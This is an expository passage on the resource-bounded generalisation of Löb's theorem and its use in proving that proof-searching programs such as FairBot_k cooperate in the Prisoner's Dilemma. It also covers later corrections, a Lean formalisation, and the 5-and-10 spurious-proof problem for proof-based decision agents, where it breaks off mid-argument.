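The journal version, Critch (2019), *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem*, appeared three years later. The preprint's abstract focuses on the theorem's implications for the game theory of bounded agents, while the journal abstract presents the theorem as a result about proof systems with limited resources, such as theorem provers, and gives the cooperation of agents as a second theorem.

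*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) restates the journal theorem for linear ℰ. It takes f to be increasing and requires the premise only for k above some k₁, which is enough because the proof uses the premise only for large k. But its growth condition is too weak as written, because it requires f(k) to exceed c lg k for *some* positive constant c, and the proof needs this for every positive c.

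For example, let p(k) be the false sentence "k ≠ k", with k written in binary, and let f(k) be half of lg k, rounded down. In a system like that of Duclaux and colleagues, a proof is at least as long as its conclusion, so p(k) has no proof of f(k) or fewer symbols. T can prove this for all k, so the premise holds trivially, but the conclusion is false for every k. Reading "increasing" as "strictly increasing" would rule out this f, but Critch, Dennis and Russell also apply the theorem with f(k) = ⌊k/2⌋, which is not strictly increasing either.

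### A diagonal lemma with a parameter

The proof needs a self-referential sentence for each k. The ordinary diagonal lemma can produce them one at a time, but each would come with its own proof, and T cannot combine infinitely many proofs into one. Critch therefore uses a parametric version. For every formula F(x, k) there is a formula ψ(k) such that

⊢ ∀k (ψ(k) ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝, k)).

The construction is the same as before, except that k remains a variable. Let e be the function that takes the code of a formula θ(x, k) and returns the code of θ(⌜θ⌝, k). Let β(x, k) be F(e(x), k), and let ψ(k) be β(⌜β⌝, k). Then ψ(k) is F(e(⌜β⌝), k), and e(⌜β⌝) is the code of ψ.

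Here ⌜ψ⌝ is the code of a formula with a free variable. Given this code and a number k, T can compute the code of the sentence in which the numeral for k replaces the variable. F can therefore express a claim about proofs of ψ(k) for the same k.

### The proof line by line

The proof uses two limits on proof length, g(k) and h(k). The self-referential formula ψ(k) amounts to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". The limit h(k) is large enough to allow a proof that ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. Filling in numerals and applying modus ponens add at most r(k) symbols in total, where r(k) is a constant multiple of lg k.

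In the lines below, f, g, h and r stand for f(k), g(k), h(k) and r(k). T proves each line as a single statement about all sufficiently large k.

1. ⊢ ψ(k) ↔ (□_g ψ(k) → p(k)), by the parametric diagonal lemma.
2. ⊢ □_r (ψ(k) → (□_g ψ(k) → p(k))), by instantiation from line 1.
3. ⊢ □_g ψ(k) → □_{g+r} (□_g ψ(k) → p(k)), by distribution from line 2.
4. ⊢ □_g ψ(k) → □_h □_g ψ(k), by internal necessitation, if h ≥ ℰ(g).
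5. ⊢ □_g ψ(k) → □_{g+h+r} p(k), by distribution from lines 3 and 4.
6. ⊢ □_g ψ(k) → □_f p(k), from line 5, if g + h + r ≤ f.
7. ⊢ □_g ψ(k) → p(k), from line 6 and the premise of the theorem.
8. ⊢ ψ(k), from lines 1 and 7.
9. ⊢ □_g ψ(k), by instantiation from line 8, if g ≥ r.
10. ⊢ p(k), from lines 7 and 9.

The theorem needs one proof for all k because of line 9. Lines 1 to 8 form a single proof of fixed length with k as a variable, so each ψ(k) has a proof of about lg k symbols, and g(k) eventually exceeds that. If T had proved □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for one particular k by checking every string, the resulting proof of ψ(k) would be much longer than g(k), and line 9 would fail.

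Line 9 requires g to be large, but lines 4 and 6 require it to be small enough for ℰ(g) to fit within f. We also have to choose g before we know r, because the constant in r depends on the length of the proof in lines 1 to 8, and that proof contains the definition of g. So g must outgrow every multiple of lg k, and f must therefore outgrow ℰ(C lg k) for *every* C.

Critch, Dennis and Russell point out that this argument does not depend on the order in which a program tries strings. Slepnev's gap is exponential because his argument does depend on that order.

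Critch, Dennis and Russell find the proof unsatisfying because the meaning of ψ is hard to relate to the agents. They conjecture that Löb's theorem has a more direct proof, in which the whole proof refers to itself: "This proof is a proof of C. Therefore □C. By assumption, □C → C. Therefore C." One difficulty is that, to derive □C from its first line, the proof would have to contain a verification of itself. A line-by-line verification normally takes at least as many symbols as the proof it verifies, so it would not normally fit inside that proof alongside the other steps. The proof would therefore need a shorter way to verify itself.

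### How large k has to be

Invented constants show how the conditions determine the threshold K. Let ℰ(n) = 10n, r(k) = 1,000 log₂ k and f(k) = k. With h = 10g, there are two conditions left:

- g(k) ≥ 1,000 log₂ k, from line 9.
- 11 g(k) + 1,000 log₂ k ≤ k, from line 6.

Together they require k ≥ 12,000 log₂ k, whatever g is. This holds for every k above about 212,400. So if the premise holds for every k from 213,000 on, T proves p(k) for all of these k.

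The choice of g can make an enormous difference. The table compares three choices that do not use the value of the constant in r.

| g(k) | Both conditions hold for k above about |
|---|---|
| k/12 | 212,400 |
| √k | 883 million |
| (log₂ k)² | 10^301 |

The third choice grows faster than any multiple of log₂ k, so it is enough to prove that a threshold exists. But it exceeds 1,000 log₂ k only once k reaches 2^1000. Setting g(k) = k/12 gives the lowest threshold that this proof allows with these constants.

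These thresholds are sufficient, not necessary. Below K, p(k) may still have a short proof that the ten lines don't provide.

### Could the threshold be a non-standard number?

A few months after the preprint appeared, Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, accepted that the theorem may be true but questioned whether it helps real programs. PA has non-standard models, which satisfy all its axioms but contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number. No set of first-order axioms can rule such models out, so an agent that reasons in PA cannot tell whether it is working in one. If it is, Stevens argues, K might be one of the extra elements. The theorem would then apply only to limits that no physical program can reach, and two copies of FairBot_k would never find the proof that they cooperate.

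Non-standard models also contain non-standard proofs. Stevens describes a chain of statements a₀, a₁, a₂, …, in which a₀ is an axiom and each statement implies the next. For every ordinary k, writing out the first k steps gives a proof of a_k. In a non-standard model, a chain with a non-standard number of steps also meets the definition of a proof, although it is infinitely long when seen from outside the model.

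K is an ordinary number, not a non-standard one, because the statement that K exists is made outside T. T proves a sentence containing the numeral for K, which in the invented example is "for all k > 213,000, p(k)". This numeral has finitely many digits and denotes the same ordinary number in every model of PA.

The program generates finite strings and checks whether they follow the rules of proof, so it doesn't have to work in a model. If "for all k > 213,000, p(k)" has a proof, then substituting 300,000 for k gives an ordinary finite proof of p(300,000). The program will find this proof if its limit is large enough, regardless of which models satisfy the axioms.

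Stevens's worry would be justified if the theorem gave only ⊢ ∃K ∀k > K p(k), where the existence of K is part of the statement proved. The theory U = PA + ¬Con(PA) shows why. Let p(k) be the statement that some number below k codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1. U proves that p(k) holds for all k above some K, because its added axiom is that such a code exists. But if PA is consistent, U also refutes p(k) for every standard k, so K is non-standard in every model of U.

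### Inequalities that T itself has to prove

Critch's theorem needs one further condition on what T can prove about growth rates. Line 6 uses the inequality g + h + r ≤ f *inside* T, so T has to prove it as a general statement, and its being true of all large k is not enough. Levine calls this requirement internal domination.

The theorem is false without internal domination, as the following example shows. Assume that T is consistent. Let p(k) be the sentence "no number up to k codes a T-proof of 0 = 1". Let f(k) be k if p(k) is true, and 0 otherwise.

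1. A program can compute f by checking finitely many numbers. Since T is consistent, f(k) is in fact k for every k, so f grows fast enough.
2. T proves □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for all k. Every proof has at least one symbol, so if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, f(k) is not 0. By the definition of f, p(k) is then true.
3. If T proved p(k) for all k above some K, it would prove Con(T), because any code of a contradiction lies below some such k. By the second incompleteness theorem, T does not prove this.

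The premise holds and f grows as fast as k, but the conclusion fails. T cannot prove that f(k) is greater than 0 for all large k, so the argument stops at line 6.

The functions that agents actually use don't have this problem. With f(k) = k and the constants from the worked example, T must prove that k ≥ 12,000 log₂ k for every k above 213,000. Doubling k doubles the left-hand side but adds only 12,000 to the right-hand side, so T can prove the inequality by induction.

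T also has to prove the rules for bounded boxes as general statements about k. The hardest rule to prove is internal necessitation in line 4, because T has to prove that it can verify each of its own proofs of at most g(k) symbols with a proof of at most h(k) symbols.

### Proof checking at polynomial cost

Critch's theorem assumes that the proof system can express every computable function, write a number k in about lg k symbols, use abbreviations, and verify each of its own proofs with a second proof of limited length. Critch, Dennis and Russell assume that the second proof's length is linear in the length of the first.

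Duclaux and colleagues don't need these assumptions for their version of PA. It can express every computable function because it extends PA, and its binary numerals are short enough. They don't use abbreviations, and they replace the linear bound on the resources needed to verify proofs with a polynomial bound of degree 16. Their bounded Löb's theorem covers the case f(k) = k and concludes that p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols for every k above some threshold.

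A polynomial is good enough because the only proofs that T has to verify in the ten lines above are those of ψ(k), and their length limit g(k) need only be a little larger than a multiple of lg k. Even the 16th power of lg k is much smaller than k when k is large enough.

Duclaux and colleagues checked all their results in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. They first proved the bounded Löb's theorem assuming that internal necessitation has a suitable bound. Their later proof of that assumption takes up about 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines of code. The bound holds uniformly in k, and they show that the theory itself proves it. This establishes the internal inequalities that the theorem requires, for this system and f(k) = k.

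The guaranteed threshold can be very large, however. If ℰ(n) is n¹⁶ in the invented example instead of 10n, a threshold still exists, but k has to exceed roughly (1,000 log₂ k)¹⁶, which raises the guaranteed threshold from about 212,400 to about 10^87. A more efficient method of checking proofs inside T would lower it.

Duclaux and colleagues don't compute a threshold for their system. One reason is that they sometimes use Gödel's completeness theorem, by which T proves every sentence that is true in all models of its axioms. They use it to show that T proves the premise □_k p(k) → p(k) for all k when p(k) is the sentence that FairBot_k cooperates with its copy. The theorem guarantees that a proof exists but doesn't give the proof's length, which is needed to compute the constant in r. One could find the length by writing the proof out in full, or in principle by trying every string until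 one is a proof.

### The least possible overhead

Levine's survey includes an open problem, MAIS-01, about how much Löb's theorem lengthens proofs. If T proves □P → P in at most k symbols, then T proves P by Löb's theorem. The problem is to find the smallest function F such that P always has a proof of at most F(k, |P|) symbols, where |P| is the number of symbols in P. Here □P means that P has a proof of any length, so T cannot prove □P → P by checking every possible proof.

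The nine-line proof of Löb's theorem gives an upper bound. Its first seven lines derive a sentence ψ from the premise. Distribution and internal necessitation are general theorems of T, so using them only requires filling in the codes of particular sentences. The proof of ψ therefore has N symbols, where N is k plus some polynomial in |P|. The last two lines verify this proof inside T, which takes ℰ(N) symbols, and then derive P. The total is about N + ℰ(N), so F is at most polynomial if ℰ is. For example, if ℰ(n) were 10n, the proof of P would have about 11N symbols.

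F also cannot be much smaller than k. Adding a short step to a proof of P gives a proof of □P → P, so even when the shortest proof of P is long, the premise has a proof only slightly longer. The difficult part of MAIS-01 is to determine where F lies between these bounds and to find explicit constants for a standard system. Levine wants a polynomial bound with such constants because it would show how many symbols a Löbian proof needs, not just that one exists.

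For the version of the problem about agents, Levine asks for a specific proof system and coding, a proof of internal domination for them, and then an explicit threshold above which two copies of FairBot_k cooperate. In September 2026 he still listed this threshold as open, although he knew of the Lean formalisation by Duclaux and colleagues.

He suggests starting with an experiment that implements bounded proof search in a weak theory for two fully specified agents and records the smallest k at which they cooperate. Repeating this for a family of agents would show whether this threshold grows polynomially with the length of their descriptions. The measurements could also show how far the thresholds from the ten-line proof exceed the smallest limits that work.

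## Programs that cooperate when they find a proof

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Critch uses the payoffs below, with player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting instead of cooperating raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. Standard game theory therefore predicts that both will defect, although both would be better off if both cooperated.

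The prediction changes if the players are programs that read each other's source code before choosing. A program can then cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everything else. If both designers submit this program, both get 2, and neither can gain by submitting a different one, because the other program would defect against it. Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium in 2004. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces the copy-checking program back to R. Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988). This cooperation is fragile, because adding a comment to either program makes both defect.

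FairBot_k considers what its opponent will do instead of how its opponent's code is written.

```
program FairBot_k(opponent):
    for each string s of at most k symbols:
        if s is a proof in T that opponent(FairBot_k) = C:
            output C and halt
    output D and halt
```

Here `opponent(FairBot_k)` is the action the opponent chooses after reading FairBot_k's code. If T is sound, FairBot_k never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because it would first have to find a proof of a false statement.

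### From unlimited to limited searches

Oesterheld credits FairBot to unpublished work by Slepnev, who also discussed cooperation through proof search in the blog post *AI cooperation in practice*. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues published a version of FairBot with no limit on proof length and used Löb's theorem to show that two copies of it cooperate.

FairBot belongs to a family of "modal agents", whose choices can be written as formulas of provability logic. If p is the statement that the first of two FairBots cooperates and q is the statement that the second does, then p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p. From these equivalences, GL, the logic of unbounded provability, proves both p and q. An algorithm can decide which formulas GL proves, so it can also work out the result of any match between modal agents.

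However, these agents are not algorithms. If FairBot searches without a limit and its opponent always defects, the search never ends, so FairBot never defects. To defect, it would have to determine that no proof exists, which no algorithm can do in general. Critch objected that such agents cannot run on a physical computer, so it remained open whether real programs could cooperate in the same way.

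### Two copies of FairBot_k

Most people expect two copies of FairBot_k to defect against each other. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation, such as that the programs will cooperate because it is better for them. Critch, Dennis and Russell later asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% predicted defection after about five minutes of discussion in small groups.

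The usual reasoning is that each copy cooperates only after finding a proof that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first. To prove that the second copy cooperates, the first would apparently have to prove that the second finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on forever, which could not fit in a proof of k symbols.

But a proof about the two programs does not have to retrace their searches. Let p(k) be the sentence "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k".

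1. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot_k's search finds one, so FairBot_k cooperates and p(k) is true. T can read this off the code for all k at once, which gives ⊢ ∀k (□_k p(k) → p(k)).
2. By the bounded Löb's theorem with f(k) = k, there is a number K such that ⊢ ∀k > K p(k).
3. As with SelfSearch_k, this gives p(k) a proof that fits within the limit when k is large, so both copies find a proof and cooperate.

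For small k, no proof of p(k) fits within the limit, so both copies defect. Even against a program that always cooperates, FairBot_k defects until k is large enough to fit the easy proof that the program cooperates.

Cooperation between the copies for some k below the guaranteed threshold does not imply cooperation for k + 1, because p(k) and p(k + 1) are different sentences about different programs.

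Trying every string takes exponential time. Critch, Dennis and Russell note that if both programs tried a proof of their own cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that two versions with a good heuristic search could cooperate on an ordinary retail computer.

The programs don't have to be deterministic either. Suppose a program searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. For large k, two copies both find a proof, so each cooperates with probability q. The probability that both cooperate is therefore at least 2q − 1, and is exactly q² if their random choices are independent. For q = 0.9, these figures are 0.8 and 0.81.

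No program can defect against FairBot_k while FairBot_k cooperates, because FairBot_k cooperates only after proving that its opponent does. Critch uses this to answer the objection that FairBot_k should defect at the last moment. Critch imagines two FairBots running in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same time. Neither answer can affect the other, so printing D seems to raise a payoff from 2 to 3. But a program that would print D at the last moment has different code, and FairBot_k reads that code before choosing.

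### Programs with different code and different limits

Critch's second theorem extends this result to pairs of unequal programs. It requires the programs to search longer when the opponent's code is longer. Let G be an increasing function and let ℓ be the length of the opponent's code. A program A_k with parameter k is G-fair if T proves:

□_{k+G(ℓ)} (the opponent cooperates with A_k) → A_k cooperates with the opponent.

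A_k is G-fair if it cooperates whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols that its opponent cooperates. FairBot_k becomes G-fair if we add G(ℓ) to its limit. A G-fair program doesn't have to defect when there is no such proof, so a program that always cooperates is also G-fair.

The theorem states that if G grows fast enough, then for any G-fair programs A_m and B_n there is a threshold r such that the programs cooperate whenever m and n are both greater than r. The two programs can have very different limits and come from different programmers.

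With a fixed limit this would be false. Suppose FairBot_m, without the extra allowance, meets FairBot_n, and n is larger than 2^m. FairBot_m has to prove a sentence that contains the code of FairBot_n, which contains n. Written in binary, n has more than m digits, so the sentence alone is too long and FairBot_m defects. Increasing m does not solve the problem, because some n is always larger than 2^m.

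The proof applies the bounded version of Löb's theorem to a single sentence about many matches. Let p(k) be the statement that A_m and B_n cooperate with each other for all m and n greater than k. Let f be the function in that theorem.

1. Suppose that p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. Substituting numerals for m and n gives a proof that A_m and B_n cooperate. By the instantiation rule, used twice, it has at most about 4f(k) + 2 lg m + lg n symbols.
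2. A_m can search up to m + G(ℓ), where ℓ is the length of B_n's code. This code contains n, so ℓ is greater than lg n. Critch requires G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ), which makes the allowance larger than 6f(n).
3. Since n is greater than k, the allowance covers 4f(k) + lg n, and m covers 2 lg m and the constants. So A_m finds a proof that B_n cooperates, and it cooperates. The same argument applies to B_n.
4. So T proves □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for all large k, and the bounded Löb's theorem gives p(k) for all k above some K. Any such k can serve as the threshold r.

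If the work of checking a proof inside T grows linearly with the proof's length, f(k) can be (lg k)², and G(ℓ) only has to exceed 6ℓ². With G(ℓ) = 7ℓ², an opponent with 1,000 characters of code would add 7 million symbols to the proof length limit.

Levine asks for an explicit threshold for two copies of FairBot_k and says to use "the repaired cooperation argument", but he does not say in the problem statement what needed repair. Critch's 2016 proof leaves several details to fill in. It assumes that the code of A_m is longer than lg m, which is true if m appears as a binary numeral but not if the programmer wrote something like 10^100. It also uses the instantiation rule on a hypothetical proof of p(k), although the rule as stated covers only theorems that T has already proved. Finally, p(k) is about numbers greater than k, so its instances also require proofs that m and n are greater than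 k, and Critch does not count the symbols in those proofs. These gaps look repairable, but an explicit threshold would have to account for them.

A FairBot with a large limit therefore cooperates with many programs, but only if it can verify that they will cooperate. Critch, Dennis and Russell describe this as rewarding "legible" cooperation. FairBot_k may defect against a program that always cooperates if the program's code is so tangled that the proof of its cooperation is too long. FairBot_k cooperates with G-fair programs, which themselves reward legible cooperation. Critch, Dennis and Russell ask under what conditions a population that contains FairBots would evolve until all its members are G-fair.

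Oesterheld shows that FairBot with no limit on proof length also cooperates with a program that usually simulates its opponent and copies the result, but with a small probability cooperates without running the simulation.

### The program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection

CupodBot_k is FairBot_k with C and D exchanged. It searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent will defect against it. If it finds one, it defects; otherwise it cooperates. Critch, Dennis and Russell introduced it as CUPOD, short for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection".

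Against a program that always defects, CupodBot_k cooperates when k is 10, because no proof that the opponent defects fits in 10 characters. When k is a billion, which allows proofs of up to about 200,000 pages, CupodBot_k finds a proof that the opponent defects, so it defects too.

Two copies of CupodBot_k defect against each other when k is large. The derivation is the same as for FairBot_k, except that p(k) is now the statement that CupodBot_k defects against CupodBot_k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, the program finds a proof and defects, so T proves □_k p(k) → p(k) for all k. By the bounded Löb's theorem, p(k) has a short proof for large k, and both copies find one.

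When k is large enough, two copies of CupodBot_k defect against each other, while two copies of FairBot_k cooperate. Many readers expected CupodBot_k to cooperate with its copy more easily than FairBot_k does, because it cooperates by default and, if T is sound, never defects against a program that cooperates with it. But the proof search makes a prediction of either action self-fulfilling, so the outcome depends on which action the programs try to prove. Critch, Dennis and Russell suggest that something similar could happen to two institutions that cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they then open their internal rules to each other, both may start to defect.

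### FairBot_k against its mirror image

Critch, Dennis and Russell conjectured that FairBot_k defects and CupodBot_k cooperates when they meet, at least for large k, but they couldn't prove it. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they take opposite actions. FairBot_k cannot cooperate when its opponent defects, so it would have to be the one that defects.

The claim about symmetry was the problem, because exchanging C and D in a program's code does not exchange them inside the proof checker. For example, if T represents one action as 0 and the other as 1, a proof about one action might be a few symbols shorter than the corresponding proof about the other. One program's search could then succeed while its mirror image's search failed.

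Duclaux and colleagues settled the question in 2026 by choosing a proof system in which this cannot happen. They add two constants to the language of PA, c_C for cooperation and c_D for defection, and one axiom about them:

(c_C = 0 and c_D = 1) or (c_C = 1 and c_D = 0).

The axiom doesn't specify which action is 0 and which is 1. A second axiom makes the same statement with c_C and c_D exchanged. It follows from the first, but including it as an axiom means that proofs don't need extra symbols to derive it.

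Write 𝒯φ for the sentence φ with c_C and c_D exchanged throughout. The argument then has four steps.

Exchanging c_C and c_D in every line of a proof of φ gives a proof of 𝒯φ with the same number of symbols. Each logical step remains valid because the logical rules work the same way for any constant. The axioms of PA don't mention the constants, and the exchange turns each of the two new axioms into the other. Therefore φ has a proof of at most k symbols if and only if 𝒯φ does.

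**Exchanging the constants c_C and c_D in a sentence about programs gives the same sentence about their mirror images.** A sentence would normally refer to FairBot_k by a code number, which the exchange leaves unchanged, so the new sentence would still be about FairBot_k instead of CupodBot_k. Duclaux and colleagues therefore give mirror images matching names, both built from the smaller of their two code numbers. If FairBot_k has the smaller number N, its name means "program N, with c_C for action 0 and c_D for action 1". CupodBot_k's name is the same with c_C and c_D exchanged, so exchanging the constants in either name gives the other.

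**Exchanging C and D in both programs exchanges them in the outcome.** The program 𝒯π is π with C and D exchanged everywhere, including in the sentences it tries to prove. When π searches for a proof of φ, 𝒯π searches for a proof of 𝒯φ with the same limit. By the first step, both searches succeed or both fail. The programs' other steps also correspond, so if π plays a against π′, then 𝒯π plays the opposite of a against 𝒯π′.

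**The two programs choose opposite actions.** Suppose FairBot_k plays a and CupodBot_k plays b when they meet. Exchanging C and D in both programs turns each program into the other. By the third step, CupodBot_k now plays the opposite of a. But this is the same match with the players listed in the other order, so CupodBot_k still plays b. Therefore, b is the opposite of a.

This leaves two possible outcomes. Since their system is sound, FairBot_k does not cooperate with a program that defects. So FairBot_k defects and CupodBot_k cooperates.

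The result holds for every k, not just large k, because the argument never estimates the length of a proof. It also means that each program fails to find a proof of a true statement. FairBot_k finds no proof within k symbols that CupodBot_k cooperates, and CupodBot_k finds none that FairBot_k defects. As with the bounded Gödel sentence, the system does prove both statements, but every proof is longer than k symbols.

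The solution is specific to this proof system. Critch, Dennis and Russell posed the problem for an unspecified extension of PA, and the first step of the argument may fail in a system that treats the two actions differently.

### Proving an implication instead of an action

The program CIMCIC cooperates if it proves, within k symbols, that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Critch, Dennis and Russell show that for large k, CIMCIC cooperates with a copy of itself and with FairBot_k. Adding a few lines to a short proof that both players cooperate turns it into a proof of the implication, so the bounded Löb's theorem applies, now with f(k) = ⌊k/2⌋ to leave room for those lines.

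They also proposed DIMCID, which defects if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's *defection*, and otherwise cooperates. It is meant to defect first against opponents that would take advantage of it. In Example 5.3(a), which they marked as easy, they claimed that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates. The claim seems obvious, since that opponent never takes advantage of anyone.

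Duclaux and colleagues show that, for large enough k, the claim is false and DIMCID defects against every program. Let p(k) be the statement that DIMCID defects against the opponent, and q(k) the statement that the opponent defects against DIMCID.

1. DIMCID searches for a proof of "if not p(k), then q(k)". In ordinary logic this is equivalent to "p(k) or q(k)".
2. "p(k) or q(k)" follows from p(k) alone. So a proof of p(k) of at most k/2 symbols leaves plenty of room, when k is large, for the extra steps that turn it into a proof of the sentence DIMCID is looking for.
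3. If DIMCID finds such a proof, it defects, which makes p(k) true. So T proves □_⌊k/2⌋ p(k) → p(k) for all large k.
4. By the bounded Löb's theorem, T proves p(k) for all k above some threshold.

This argument does not depend on the opponent's behaviour. An implication with a false premise counts as true, so a proof that DIMCID defects also proves that its cooperation would imply anything. Critch, Dennis and Russell had used similar reasoning to show that two copies of DIMCID defect, but did not apply it to an opponent that always cooperates. The correction also settles another of their open problems. FairBot_k and DIMCID both defect for large k, because DIMCID defects against everyone and FairBot_k never finds a proof that DIMCID cooperates.

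CIMCIC doesn't have the corresponding flaw. A proof that CIMCIC defects would also prove the implication it searches for, but CIMCIC would cooperate on finding that proof, making its conclusion false. If T is sound, no such proof exists within the limit. CIMCIC therefore finds no proof against a program that always defects, so it defects.

### Cooperation without Löb's theorem

James Payor found a way for programs to cooperate that does not need Löb's theorem. Let E be the sentence "both programs cooperate". Each program tries ever longer strings until it finds a proof of □E → E, and then cooperates. This formula means that both programs will cooperate if their cooperation is provable. If both programs follow this rule, T proves □(□E → E) → E from their code, and the following lemma applies.

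Payor's lemma: if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

1. ⊢ x → (□x → x), because "if x, then x follows from anything" is a tautology.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), by necessitation and distribution from line 1.
3. ⊢ □x → x, from line 2 and the assumption.
4. ⊢ □(□x → x), by necessitation from line 3.
5. ⊢ x, from line 4 and the assumption.

By line 3, T proves □E → E, so both programs find a proof and cooperate. The proof uses neither a self-referential sentence nor internal necessitation, the rule that makes proofs grow most in the bounded Löb's theorem.

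Löb's theorem still explains why the programs are safe. T proves □E → E only if it proves E, so if T is sound, a program that follows this rule cooperates only when its opponent does. But the program's search never ends if there is no proof.

To make the programs halt, we limit each one's search to proofs of □_m E → E with at most k symbols, where the inner limit m may depend on k. A program defects if it finds no such proof. The five lines still hold once proof lengths are added. As before, let r be a constant multiple of lg k, large enough to cover the length added by substituting numerals and joining proofs.

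1. A proof of E of at most m symbols gives a proof of □_m E → E of at most m + r symbols.
2. If m + r ≤ k, each program's search covers that proof, so both cooperate. T therefore proves □_m E → E for all large k.
3. This is a single proof for all large k, so each instance takes at most r symbols. For large k it fits within the limit, and both programs find a proof and cooperate.

These lines do not use the proof expansion function ℰ, which measures the length needed to verify proofs inside T. In the earlier example with invented constants, r was 1,000 log₂ k and the bounded Löb's theorem guaranteed cooperation for k above about 212,400. With m = k/2, these lines guarantee it for k above about 29,700. If ℰ(n) were n¹⁶, this bound would not change, but the one from Löb's theorem would rise to about 10^87.

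However, the inner limit can make the program cooperate with an opponent that always defects. Against such an opponent, E is false and T can refute it quickly, so □_m E → E amounts to the claim that a search up to m finds no proof of E. This is nearly the finite consistency statement Con_T(m), which theories such as PA prove in a number of symbols polynomial in m. If m is small enough compared with k, the program finds such a proof, cooperates, and gets 0. With m = k/2, whether this happens depends on the constants in the proof system.

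A much larger inner limit makes the program safe again. Slepnev's bounded version of Löb's theorem gives a roughly exponential function F such that if T proves □_F(k) E → E within k symbols, T also proves E. If m is F(k) and T is sound, the program cooperates only when both programs do. Two copies still cooperate for large k because, if m has a short definition, a proof of E with slightly fewer than k symbols yields a proof of □_m E → E with at most k symbols. T therefore proves □_{k−r} E → E for large k. Because m is larger than k, the three lines above no longer apply, and the rest of the argument needs the bounded version of Löb's theorem.

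### What the Lean formalisation checks

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong, as the DIMCID example shows. Duclaux and colleagues therefore wrote their definitions and proofs in Lean 4, whose core program, the kernel, checks every step. An earlier Lean project by A. M. Berns covered the modal agents of Bárász and colleagues, whose proof searches have no length limit. Duclaux and colleagues believe their project is the first to cover programs with such limits.

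The formalisation covers the bounded version of Löb's theorem, the cooperation of two FairBots, the argument that exchanges C and D, and the result about DIMCID. It assumes no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones and leaves no proof unfinished. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 11,000 theorems and lemmas in about two months, using definitions and statements that Duclaux and colleagues designed. Lean's kernel checks every proof, so a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it.

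Lean's kernel cannot check whether the definitions express what they are meant to. Duclaux and colleagues list ten definitions for people to inspect, including those of proof length, □_k and how a program runs. Their work also relies on Foundation, an existing Lean library for mathematical logic.

Lean checks proofs about what the programs' searches would find, without running the searches, which would take far too long. Some of these results, such as the one for FairBot_k against CupodBot_k, hold for every k, while others, such as the cooperation of two FairBots, hold only for large k.

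The nine pairings in their main table that depend on a hinge remain conditional. Lean checks which outcome follows on each side of the hinge, and the formalisation assumes neither side.

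## Programs that choose an action by proving its consequences

FairBot_k searches for a proof of one particular sentence. A more general program starts with a list of possible actions and the source code of the world it acts in, and tries to prove what each action leads to. This idea is part of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 for situations where outcomes can depend on what a program would decide, and not only on what it physically does.

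Slepnev described such a program in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). The world is a program U that takes no input and returns a payoff. U runs the program A at one or more points, and A has the source code of both programs. Here is a version of A that records only the first payoff it can prove for each action.

```
program A:
    for each action a:
        search the proofs in T of at most k symbols, in a fixed order,
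            for a proof of a sentence "if A() = a, then U() = u"
        record the first such u for a
    output the action with the highest recorded payoff
```

Replacing A with each action in turn and running U would require someone to first find every place where U depends on A, including copies of A written in different code. A proof search can find these copies without anyone identifying them beforehand.

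Newcomb's problem is a standard example. An open box holds $1,000. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicts that A will take only the closed box, and otherwise leaves it empty. If the prediction comes from running A, then T easily proves that taking only the closed box pays $1,000,000 and that taking both pays $1,000, so A takes only the closed box.

### Five dollars or ten

The trouble with this design shows up in a much easier choice.

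```
program U:
    if A() = 5:
        return 5
    otherwise:
        return 10
```

A can take 5 dollars or 10 dollars. The code of U gives short proofs of "if A() = 5, then U() = 5" and "if A() = 10, then U() = 10", without analyzing A's code. If A finds these proofs, it takes 10.

Now suppose that A first finds a proof of this sentence:

> If A() = 5, the payoff is 5, and if A() = 10, the payoff is 0.

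A records 5 for the first action and 0 for the second, so it takes the first action. This makes the first half of the sentence true, and the second half is true because its condition is false. So the proof contains no mistake, even though it led A to the worse action.

Proofs like this are called spurious proofs, and this example is known as the 5-and-10 problem. T has a spurious proof whenever A takes 5. The proof can trace A's run to show that A() is not 10, from which it follows that taking 10 pays 0, or equally that it pays a million. A spurious proof is dangerous only if it is short enough for A to find before it decides.

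### Why a larger limit does not help

Löb's theorem shows that such a proof can exist even though its conclusion is true only if A finds the proof. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) derives this for searches without a length limit. The bounded version of the theorem extends the result to A_k, the program above with length limit k.

Suppose A_k tries possible payoffs in a fixed order. For the action 5 it first looks for a proof that the payoff is 5, and for the action 10 it first looks for a proof that the payoff is 0. Let S(k) be the sentence "if A_k() = 10, then U() = 0".

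1. The proof that taking 5 pays 5 has a length of about lg k, because it only has to name A_k and read the code of U. For large k it fits within the limit, so A_k records 5 for the action 5.
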